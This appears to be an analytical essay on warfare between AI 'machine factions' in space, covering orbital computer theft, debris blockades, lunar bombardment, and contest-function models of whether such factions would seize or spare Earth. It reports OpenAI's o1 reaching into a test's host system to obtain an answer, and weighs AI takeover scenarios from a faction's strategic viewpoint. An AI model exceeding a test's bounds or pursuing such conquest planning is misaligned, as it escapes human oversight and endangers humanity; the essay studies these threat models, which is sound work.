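Forethought concludes that computers in orbit would be harder to steal from than those on the ground, but easier to destroy. Theft matters because anyone who copies an AI system's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the system. A satellite has no staff to bribe and no visitors who might plug in a device, and its designers can leave out docking ports and removable storage. The ground stations are the weak point. In 2022 attackers got into the satellite operator Viasat's ground network and disabled thousands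 of modems across Europe.

Destroying satellites one at a time is expensive. Forethought estimates that an interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars, while replacing a satellite costs a few million. It thinks the defender of a large constellation would probably have the advantage, because an attacker has to manoeuvre against each satellite separately while the defender launches replacements in batches.

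That comparison is too favourable to the defender because it uses the price of a communications satellite, a few million dollars. Forethought's own example of a computing satellite carries $9 million worth of chips. An interceptor also needs only about a seventh as much energy per kilogram as its target, because it has to reach the satellite's height but not its orbital speed. If factories mass-produced both interceptors and satellites, the price gap could close or reverse.

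### The claim that space is the high ground

An army on a hill can see and shoot further than the army below it. The Space Review shows strategists how to treat gravity as similar terrain, with Earth at the bottom of a well. Many military writers conclude that whoever holds space can dominate the ground.

The American strategist Everett Dolman made the best-known case for this in his book *Astropolitik* (2002). According to Havercroft and Duvall's summary in *Critical astropolitics*, he thought a state that controlled low orbit would control all the space near Earth, and could therefore dominate the planet. He wanted the United States to withdraw from the treaties that restrict the use of space and to put weapons in low orbit that could stop any other state from deploying its own there. Under his plan, other countries could still enter space to trade.

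The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepted the same premise in 1983 and drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that "a monopoly of effective space power would be irresistible", and proposed joint missions and shared surveillance satellites so that no state would gain such a monopoly.

Havercroft and Duvall object to Dolman mainly on political grounds. Dolman expected American control to be benign because the government answers to its people, but Americans are only about 5 per cent of humanity. This is a good objection to the policy, but it has little bearing on whether the strategy would work, which is what a machine faction would want to know.

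Bowen, in *Space is not a High Ground*, disputes the military claim itself. He accepts that satellites are very useful, but argues that controlling space doesn't by itself bring decisive control of Earth, because forces on land, at sea and in the air still have to exploit the advantage. According to a review of his theory by E-International Relations, he compares Earth orbit to a coastline, which ships can use but which is within range of guns on the shore.

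A satellite in low orbit, 550 kilometres up, can see only about 4 per cent of Earth's surface at any moment, so a faction would need at least 25 satellites to keep one above a given place at all times. An opponent on the ground can concentrate all its forces at that place and wait.

Dolman himself conceded part of the claim in *New Frontiers, Old Realities* (Dolman, 2012), where he wrote that space weapons could punish a state but "offer no advantage in the mission of territorial occupation". He meant this to reassure other countries. The limitation would be serious for a faction that wanted Earth's mines and factories, because the faction would still have to land an army.

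### Rocks thrown from orbit, the Moon and the asteroids

In Robert Heinlein's 1966 novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, rebels on the Moon win independence by throwing rocks at Earth. Readers of a blog post by Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argued over whether this would work. One said that whoever held the asteroids would only need to roll rocks downhill, and another replied that "there is no downhill in space".

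A rock that reaches Earth from the Moon arrives at about 11 kilometres per second. Each kilogram then carries:

½ × (11,000 m/s)² = 6 × 10⁷ J, or 60 MJ

This is about 14 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. But the faction must first change the object's speed, because an object in a stable orbit does not fall on its own.

| Starting point | Change needed | Travel time to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | Slow down by about 2 per cent | 30 to 45 minutes, often after hours of waiting to pass over the right region |
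| Moon | Escape the Moon and cancel most of its motion around Earth | 3 to 5 days |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | Change speed by about 5 km/s | About 15 months |

An object in low orbit needs to lose only a little speed to enter the atmosphere, where drag brings it down. The sceptical reader was wrong to think it must first lose all its speed, but his conclusion still holds for anything launched from Earth. Such an object can hit the ground with at most the energy it had in orbit, about a tenth of what Starship would have used to put it there. It also wouldn't arrive sooner than a long-range missile, which can travel between continents in half an hour.

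The Moon, by contrast, is high ground in terms of energy. Launching a kilogram from the Moon to Earth takes a little over 3 MJ, and it arrives with about 60 MJ because Earth's gravity supplies nearly all of the other 57. A faction on Earth has to use about 60 MJ per kilogram to reach the Moon, and its projectile arrives with only about 3 MJ per kilogram.

The high ground matters less to a faction with nuclear weapons. Each kilogram of a modern warhead releases roughly as much energy as 1,000 tonnes of TNT, so the warhead's speed on arrival adds very little. It would take about 1,000 tonnes of Moon rock to match the Hiroshima bomb. A single boulder of that mass would be nearly nine metres wide, and natural rocks of that size usually break up high in the atmosphere.

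#### Asteroids and *Dark Skies*

A large asteroid could do far more damage than any warhead, and one of Deudney's main fears is that someone will deliberately steer one into Earth. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that long-range missiles, which travel through space, have already made the world more dangerous by making nuclear war more likely. He expects settlements beyond Earth to add new dangers, including wars between worlds and asteroid attacks. He thinks humanity should not colonise space for at least the next several centuries.

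Crawford's *Book review* (2022) accepts much of this. Crawford, a planetary scientist, agrees that if nobody governs relations between worlds, a deliberate asteroid strike in the next few centuries is almost certainly more likely than a natural impact that destroys civilisation. (This is a weak claim, since asteroids a kilometre wide hit Earth only about once in 500,000 years.) But he rejects Deudney's remedy of giving up space settlement. He thinks people will settle space anyway, and he would rather bring the settlements into a federal world government from the start. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023) criticises Deudney for offering little support for his prediction that giving up settlement would turn out better.

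The critics' best arguments concern how to prevent such a war, so they don't help once one has started. But a defender who saw an incoming asteroid in time would have a much easier job than the attacker, unless the attacker kept correcting its course or guarded it on the way. To send an asteroid from the middle of the belt towards Earth, the attacker would have to change its speed by about 5,000 metres per second. The asteroid would then take more than a year to arrive, and a push of less than half a metre per second early in the journey would make it miss.

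An asteroid that large would also destroy most of what made Earth worth taking, so only a faction that had given up on owning the planet would have a reason to use one.

### Debris as a blockade

Dolman's rule about position is "Control is desirable, contestation is imperative", which means that a side unable to hold a place must at least stop its enemy from using it freely. The rule suggests that a faction already established in space might try to keep its rival from leaving Earth. It could attack launch sites, which are few and hard to hide, or try to fill low orbits with debris.

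Orbit around Earth already contains a good deal of debris. The National's *Could space junk keep us trapped on Earth?* (2025) reports European Space Agency figures of about 54,000 objects larger than 10 centimetres and 1.2 million between 1 and 10 centimetres. So far the debris has done little harm. Forethought found no confirmed failure from a debris strike in about 27,000 satellite-years of operating SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which make more than 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year.

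Growth could change this without anyone intending it. In a *Kessler syndrome*, each collision creates fragments that cause more collisions. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) judges this more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep breaking traffic and disposal rules and nobody improves avoidance or cleanup. Its author calls the research note rough.

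#### How long debris lasts

A trace of air at these heights slows debris until it falls. According to Forethought, debris below 300 kilometres comes down within days or weeks, but debris above 600 kilometres stays up for many years. Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Space debris* notes that thousands of pieces from a 2009 collision between two satellites are still in orbit. Smaller fragments generally fall sooner than larger ones at the same height, so if a chain reaction broke everything into small pieces, the debris would eventually clear, and anyone who wanted a lasting barrier would have to keep replacing it.

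#### Whom it hurts

Fox (2026), in *An Opportunity of Global Significance for the US Space Force*, compares debris to sea mines. The comparison is useful but inexact, because mines threaten ships that pass through a strait. Debris is much more dangerous to a satellite, which stays in the crowded region for years, than to a rocket bound for deep space, which crosses it in about eight minutes.

Forethought estimated the danger to each, here for today and for a very pessimistic version of an accidental chain reaction:

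| Situation | Destructive collisions per satellite each year | Destructive collisions per departing rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 0.0000005 |
| After an extreme chain reaction | about 100 | 0.25 |

In the second case only about one satellite in seven would survive a week, yet 78 per cent of rockets would still get through. A faction could make up for the lost rockets by launching 28 per cent more.

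If the debris were much denser, sending more rockets would stop working, but shielding might not. The chance that a rocket gets through is:

P = e^(−C/p)

Here C is the number of destructive collisions an unprotected rocket would expect, and p is the factor by which shielding reduces them. With C at 10 and no shielding, about one rocket in 22,000 survives. If shielding stops 99 per cent of the dangerous impacts, p is 100 and about 90 per cent survive. Forethought therefore thinks it more likely than not that departing rockets would eventually get through a debris blockade. It is less sure how well shields would work against debris chosen to defeat them.

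Geography also helps rockets get through, because debris spreads around the planet and a blockader has no chokepoint like the Strait of Gibraltar to close. Using debris thrown from the Moon would be harder still, because unless something slowed it down, it would swing past Earth and back out on an orbit of about ten days.

Perkovich (2022), in *Review of Dark Skies*, warns that if conflict sets off cascading collisions, "there will be no salvation in and through space". The warning is fair for anyone who depends on satellites in low orbit, but based on Forethought's figures, it is probably wrong about reaching the rest of the solar system.

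Debris would also destroy the attacker's own satellites in those orbits. Fox reports that the US Space Force's planning guide mentions debris only once, in a passage that emphasises temporary and reversible ways of denying space to an enemy. A power with thousands of satellites has good reason to prefer such methods. Forethought worries more about attackers with few satellites of their own. It says it didn't study attacks on launch sites or ascending rockets, which could work much better than debris.

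### Earth against the Moon and asteroids

Suppose faction A holds Earth and faction B holds the Moon and the asteroids. Each runs an industry on 2 × 10¹³ W, as much power as humanity uses now. B would probably need decades to grow that large from a small start, so this scenario comes late in a long rivalry.

#### Shelter

Both can put their computers under rock, but only A has deep water and air. B depends more on equipment that it can't bury. If its solar collectors turn a third of the light into power, it needs about 44,000 square kilometres of them, roughly the area of Denmark. It needs more if they stand on the Moon, where night lasts two weeks. It also needs more than 20,000 square kilometres of radiators if they run at 40 °C. An enemy could see all of this equipment from Earth.

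A is worse off if it relies on solar power. At 40 watts per square metre, solar film would have to cover about 500,000 square kilometres, the area of Spain. But if it lost its panels, A could still run on coal, gas and nuclear reactors. The Moon has no coal or gas, and nobody has found rich uranium ore there.

B's best protection is distance. The asteroid belt contains more than a million asteroids over a kilometre wide, and most are at least a year's journey from Earth on the most fuel-efficient routes. A could attack B's lunar factories within days, but searching the belt would take many years. A small factory inside an asteroid might stay hidden, although one that used a gigawatt would make a three-kilometre asteroid give off about twice its natural heat.

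#### Position

Low orbit would favour A. Its interceptors could get there in minutes, while anything B sent from the Moon would take days. A might not be able to keep satellites there safely, but it could probably prevent B from doing so.

B would have the advantage in a long bombardment. If it used 1 per cent of its power to throw Moon rock, with perfectly efficient launchers, it could send about 60 tonnes a second. The rock would arrive with the energy of a Hiroshima bomb every 17 seconds. These figures are upper limits, since real launchers waste energy and the atmosphere would break up much of the rock, but B could probably still ruin solar farms and cities across the planet. The launchers would be large, fixed and easy to see. A could send nuclear warheads at them, so B would have to defend them throughout the bombardment.

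None of this would let B occupy Earth. Its landing craft would have to come down through the atmosphere, glowing with heat, towards an enemy that had been able to watch them approach for days.

#### Denial

B would have two reasons to attack Earth even if it didn't want to own it. A could launch weapons from there and send seed factories to compete for the asteroids. Destroying launch sites would delay both, but A could rebuild them with robots, so B would have to keep attacking. Debris in low orbit would do B almost no harm, because its industry is elsewhere, but would deprive A of the satellites it used to watch the Moon and guide its forces. The debris would probably not stop A's rockets from leaving.

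A would have much less reason to spread debris, because B's spacecraft could cross it as quickly as A's own, while A would lose its satellites. A could withhold the materials that the Moon lacks, but an industry as large as B's must already have found other supplies of most of them, so an embargo would have worked better decades earlier.

One of Turchin's readers suggested that space warfare might lead to peace, because most space installations would be easier to attack than to defend, and even a weak side could threaten a strong one. Peace between A and B would depend on whether each could still strike back after losing everything in the open. A reserve in the deep ocean would give A that ability, and factories scattered through the asteroid belt would give it to B. Until they built these, either might hope to win with a surprise attack, A by destroying B's lunar collectors and B by destroying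 A's launch sites.

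## How much Earth would add to a faction's strength

In the war between A and B, Earth supplied half of all industry. Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight concerns a much later stage, when machines already collect nearly all of the Sun's output. Earth would then be a tiny part of what they had, but he argues that they would take it anyway.

### Yudkowsky's billionaire

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking machines to leave that light alone to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for the same fraction of his fortune, or $77. Arnault would never notice the loss, but he still won't send $77 to a stranger who asks.

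The argument needs four premises:

- At least one machine wants more energy, however much it already has.
- Leaving Earth its sunlight would cost that machine something.
- The machine wants nothing that sparing Earth would give it.
- Humanity has nothing to sell that is worth as much as the light.

Yudkowsky defends the claim that an AI would always want more resources by pointing out that companies train AI systems to keep trying when a problem is hard. In a 2024 security test, the software that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model got into the system running the test and started a new copy of the software that gave it the answer. One test is weak evidence about what an AI would do with a star. The claim is much easier to accept in a war, because a faction that settled for a few gigawatts would soon be unable to defend itself against a faction that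 kept adding power.

He accepts the principle of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But the principle doesn't imply that trading with people is always more profitable than taking their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

One of his readers objected that taking things uses up resources. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, but it would lose more in the war than it gained. Whether the same is true of Earth depends on how much Earth would add to what the faction already has.

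### When the fraction applies

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ measures how much a faction would lose by sparing Earth, but only if the faction already uses the rest of the Sun's light. If its industry runs on as much power as humanity uses now, the sunlight that reaches Earth is about 8,500 times its supply. Without that sunlight, the faction would lose most of what it could gain in its next 13 doublings of power, unless it could grow equally fast in space.

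The fraction also depends on which resource runs short. Earth gets very little of the Sun's light but contains about half the rock and metal in the four inner planets. A faction that ran out of material before light would therefore gain a great deal from Earth. Lifting all of Earth's material into space would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, the Sun's entire output for eight days. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, though, half of Mercury is enough for a complete Dyson swarm, so light would probably run out first.

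### The cost of leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm

Yudkowsky counts only the light heading for Earth. A real gap in the collectors would let through more, because light from different parts of the Sun would pass through it in different directions. For everyone on Earth's day side to see the whole Sun, a gap in collectors orbiting at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide. It would let through 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output, some 30,000 times what reaches Earth. More collectors further out could catch most of the light that misses Earth.

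The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises another difficulty in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so they would keep drifting across the gap left for Earth's sunlight. At Mercury's distance, a collector in the plane of Earth's orbit would have to turn edge-on for about six and a half hours every 116 days.

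The other difficulty is heat. The swarm has to get rid of the energy it collects, and if it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much infrared as it now receives sunlight:

- Sunlight absorbed, as today: about 240 W/m²
- Infrared from the swarm, nearly all absorbed: about 340 W/m²
- Total: about 580 W/m²

A gap in the swarm would preserve Earth's daylight, but the swarm's waste heat would still boil the oceans, because a wet atmosphere can radiate only around 300 W/m². The faction would have to aim that heat away from Earth or reflect it with a mirror. A mirror 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, with a hole in the middle to let sunlight through, would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres wide. Its area would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's.

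If a square metre of mirror takes as many resources to build as a square metre of collector, the gap and the mirror together are equivalent to giving up about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm. This rough figure is nearly 100,000 times Yudkowsky's. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune would be $7.5 million instead of $77, which he could still spare.

### Whether anyone would pay a small cost

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that rich people often pay for things they don't need. One reader estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, enough for 1.3 million gifts of $77. Another suggested a fairer comparison, in which Arnault takes over a small company that earns its founder $77 a year and builds his whole fortune from it. The founder then asks to keep the $77 a year as a pension. Most people would find that request much harder to refuse than a stranger's request for the same amount.

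If Anyone Builds It argues that things don't happen just because they would take few resources. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would take almost no effort, yet hardly anyone does it. Few people feed the nearest anthill either, though they could easily spare the sugar. Eight billion human bodies need about 800 gigawatts, and an AI would supply that only if it preferred keeping them alive to every other use of the power.

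This answer is correct but incomplete. Sparing people would take only a small share of the solar system's resources, but that isn't a reason to spare them. Factions might still have a reason, and the disagreement is about their psychology. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses there is an 85 per cent chance that AI systems which took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people, or they might expect a reward from others who do, such as aliens.

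He also separates three things that a faint motive might lead AIs to do. Preserving Earth's environment would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AIs ended up with. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruins the planet would take less. Keeping them only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. A machine that cared very little about people could therefore save them and still use up Earth.

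The 800 gigawatts show how large the difference could be, since they amount to less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing food under lamps would take at least a hundred times as much power as the bodies that eat it.)

Greenblatt allows that an AI might never act on a very small priority, as often happens in human organisations, or might be impatient. If a month's delay lost an AI much more than a millionth of what it wanted, a faint motive would no longer be enough to make it hold back from using Earth. *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that delay matters, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach while an AI holds back. That argument is weak in peacetime, because on Greenblatt's figures even a year's delay would lose the AI almost nothing. A faction at war has a much stronger reason to hurry than the loss of distant galaxies.

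### The value of Earth in time

For a faction in a hurry, the useful question is how much sooner it would reach a given size if it had Earth. Suppose its industry doubles once every T years, and adding Earth increases its capacity by a fraction f. The time it gains is:

time gained = T × log₂(1 + f)

This is the head-start calculation for a captured plant, applied to the whole planet. The results below are illustrations, not forecasts.

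| Faction's industry in space | f | Time gained if industry doubles yearly | Time gained if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of Earth's | 1,000 | 10 years | 10 months |
| Equal to Earth's | 1 | 1 year | 1 month |
| A thousand times Earth's | 0.001 | about half a day | about an hour |
| A full Dyson swarm | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | a fiftieth of a second | less than a five-hundredth of a second |

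The first three rows count Earth's working industry, and the last counts its sunlight. The table supports both sides of the old dispute, since Earth is worth a decade to a faction with a few factories on the Moon but less than the blink of an eye to one that has finished its swarm.

The calculation treats everything on Earth as ready to use. But empty desert adds nothing when a faction first takes it, because the faction still has to build there. If its industry can grow just as fast in space, spare room on Earth doesn't help until space fills up. The ten years in the first row therefore come from factories and power plants that already exist.

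The industry in the last row already collects all the Sun's light. It can't double again without going to other stars, so a yearly doubling time doesn't apply to it. Sparing Earth would permanently reduce its energy supply by one part in 2.2 billion. If it spread to other stars and doubled every thousand years, that loss would set it back by about 20 seconds.

None of these figures subtracts what a faction would use up or lose in taking Earth. A faction with a thousand times Earth's industry could build the equivalent of that industry in half a day, so conquest would speed up its growth only if the war took less from it than it builds in that time. If growth were its only aim, such a faction should probably leave Earth alone.

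### Adding an equal enemy

A half-day lead looks very different when an equally strong enemy is growing at the same rate. To estimate what it's worth, we need a *contest function*, which turns the strength of each side into its chance of winning. Economists use these functions for lawsuits, elections and sport as well as war. According to Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, the workhorse in the economics of conflict is the ratio form:

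p = x₁ᵐ ÷ (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ)

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two sides, and m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. When m is close to zero, the result is nearly random, and when m is very large, a side with even a slight advantage is almost certain to win. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the Lanchester equations of combat are the extreme case, in which the larger force always wins.

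Suppose two factions each have a thousand times Earth's industry in space, and one of them adds Earth. It is now 0.1 per cent stronger. With m equal to 1, its chance of winning is:

1.001 ÷ (1.001 + 1) = 0.50025

The faction's chance of winning has risen by one part in 4,000. If the winner gets the whole solar system, that increase is worth, on average, a 4,000th of the Sun's output, which is about 550,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

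| m | Chance of winning with a 0.1 per cent advantage | Average gain, in multiples of Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.025% | 550,000 |
| 3 | 50.075% | 1.65 million |
| 100 | 52.5% | 55 million |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | about 510 million |
| No limit | 100% | 1.1 billion |

In the billionaire comparison, with m at 1, sparing Earth would cost Arnault $42.5 million instead of $77. If each faction's industry in space were only as large as Earth's, adding Earth would raise a faction's chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent, and sparing it would cost him $28 billion. A motive that was easily strong enough to spare Earth in peacetime might be too weak at either price.

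For small advantages, the following formula gives the average gain:

gain = E × mV ÷ 4X

E is the power Earth adds, V is the power the winner will eventually control, and X is the power each side has now. War multiplies Earth's value when V is much larger than X. The effect fades as the factions fill the solar system. If each side already held half the Sun's output and m were 1, Earth's contribution to winning would be worth only half the sunlight Earth receives.

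The calculation can also quantify Greenblatt's exception for impatient AIs. If industry doubles yearly, a faction that waits a month to spare Earth ends up about 6 per cent smaller than an equal rival that didn't wait. With m at 1, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 48.6 per cent. Its expected prize therefore falls by about 2.9 per cent, far more than the one part in a million that he thought would outweigh a faint motive to spare Earth.

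#### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the winner gets everything undamaged, that the loser gets nothing, and that a small advantage lasts until the war is decided. The third assumption is reasonable if both sides keep doubling at the same rate, because the ratio of their strengths then stays the same. The first two are more doubtful. A cautious faction might also prefer a certain small gain to an extra one-in-4,000 chance of a huge one.

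The possibility of a stalemate slightly reduces the gain. Jia and colleagues describe contest functions in which neither side may win. If two otherwise equal factions have a one-in-three chance of stalemate, the same 0.1 per cent advantage raises the chance of outright victory by one part in 4,500.

The factions might also divide the solar system without a war. Hirshleifer notes that p can be read as a share of the prize rather than the chance of winning all of it. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson considers whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. He thinks it might get only 60 per cent, especially if other countries saw the danger of letting it take more, but he doesn't rule out a large advantage for whoever moves first. In the ratio form, shares are proportional to strength when m is 1, and a country with 60 per cent of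 the strength would get a 90 per cent share if m were about 5.4.

Nobody has a good estimate of m for a war between machine factions, because there are no such wars to measure. Even for ordinary contests, Jia and colleagues discuss problems with data and with separating cause from effect, since each side chooses its effort with the other in mind. But even if m is 1, Earth's contribution to winning is worth far more than its sunlight, as long as most of the solar system is still unclaimed.

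### Heat limits and denial

How much strength Earth supplies depends on how hot its owner lets it get. Waste heat limits industry to about 4 × 10¹⁵ W for a faction that protects life, and to 2 to 3 × 10¹⁶ W for one that wants only to avoid a runaway greenhouse. The table uses 2.5 × 10¹⁶ W for the higher limit and sets m at 1. It assumes that whoever holds Earth has already built its industry up to the limit, and that the two sides are otherwise equal.

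| Who holds Earth | Faction's chance of winning if each side has 4 × 10¹⁵ W in space | Chance if each side has 4 × 10¹⁸ W in space |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 50% |
| The faction, which protects life | 67% | 50.025% |
| The faction, which doesn't | 88% | 50.16% |
| The enemy, which doesn't protect life | 12% | 49.84% |

With the smaller industry in space, the faction loses 21 percentage points by protecting life. With an industry in space a thousand times larger, the loss falls to about 0.13 points. If industry doubles every year, Earth under the lower heat limit is worth one year of growth to the faction with the smaller industry and half a day to the faction with the larger one. Under the higher limit, it is worth 2.9 years and 3.3 days. A faction that wanted to keep Earth alive would have a strong reason to build in space early, because each doubling there reduces what it gives up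 by protecting life.

A faction can also gain by only denying Earth to its enemy. If the enemy already holds the planet, destroying its industry there moves the faction from the last row to the first, a gain of 38 points with small industries in space or 0.16 points with large ones. Capturing everything intact and running it at the same heat would double that gain, much as with a single captured plant, but the faction would then have to occupy the planet.

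Earth's productivity protects it least when a faction attacks only to deny the planet to a rival. The attacker has no use for Earth's cooling water, ores or workers, so it loses nothing by ruining them. An attacker that cared about life could still bomb launch sites and power plants, but it would have to rule out hitting Earth with a large asteroid.

Denying Earth to the enemy is worth less if nobody has built there yet. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy would otherwise develop the planet fully, preventing it is worth about 4 percentage points instead of 38 when each side has 4 × 10¹⁵ W in space. A faction with a large industry in space would gain less than 0.02 points, and might do better to watch Earth and attack only if construction began.

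### When the difference in strength matters

Some contest functions use the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of the ratio. Hirshleifer proposed this one:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here k measures how much each extra unit of strength matters. The choice of formula could overturn the earlier results. Suppose each side's industry in space is as large as Earth's, and k is set so that gaining Earth raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent, as in the ratio form. With the same k, Earth would still raise the chance to 67 per cent if both sides' industries were a thousand times larger, because the difference between the sides would still be one Earth.

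The economist Hwang wrote in a Santa Fe Institute paper that there was no consensus on which form is more realistic. A fixed k is hard to believe for factions that have grown a thousandfold, because one extra tank would count as much between two armies of a thousand tanks as between two armies of one. If k shrinks in proportion as both sides grow, the two forms give the same results for small advantages, and Earth becomes less important over time under both.

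The ratio and difference forms still give different results for weak factions. A side with no forces loses everything in the ratio form but keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize, in the difference form. Hirshleifer thinks the difference form suits wars in which the loser has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A war spread across the asteroid belt would probably meet all these conditions.

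The difference form also allows two unarmed sides to stay at peace, if the prize is small compared with the resources they would use up fighting for it. In the ratio form they can never stay unarmed, because the first to build a single weapon would win everything. The solar system is a very large prize, so the difference form offers little hope of peace while its ownership is undecided. But two factions that had already divided space might still disagree about Earth, and they might not want it equally.

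In an example from Hirshleifer, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, with k at 0.04. The first side commits about 66 units of effort and gets 93 per cent of the prize. The second does best by committing no effort and still keeps 7 per cent. A faction with human citizens might similarly keep Earth against a rival that wanted only a little more power, because it would value the planet much more than the rival would. This protection disappears if the rival thinks that Earth will decide who gets everything else.

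### If both sides leave Earth alone

Sparing Earth is a large sacrifice in wartime because the enemy might take it. If two equal factions both stay away, each still has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If industry in space is a thousand times Earth's and doubles every year, each faction gives up about half a day of growth.

If one of them breaks the agreement and adds Earth's industry to its own, its chance rises to 50.025 per cent and the other's falls to 49.975. Both therefore have a reason to cheat, especially early on, when Earth's industry is large compared with what they have in space and the victim would have the least time to respond.

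Several things could make an agreement hold. Satellites can detect the heat from large industrial sites on Earth, and the other side could bomb those sites before they had produced more than it took to build them. For a faction a thousand times larger than Earth's industry, losing just 0.1 per cent of its strength in retaliation would cancel the whole gain.
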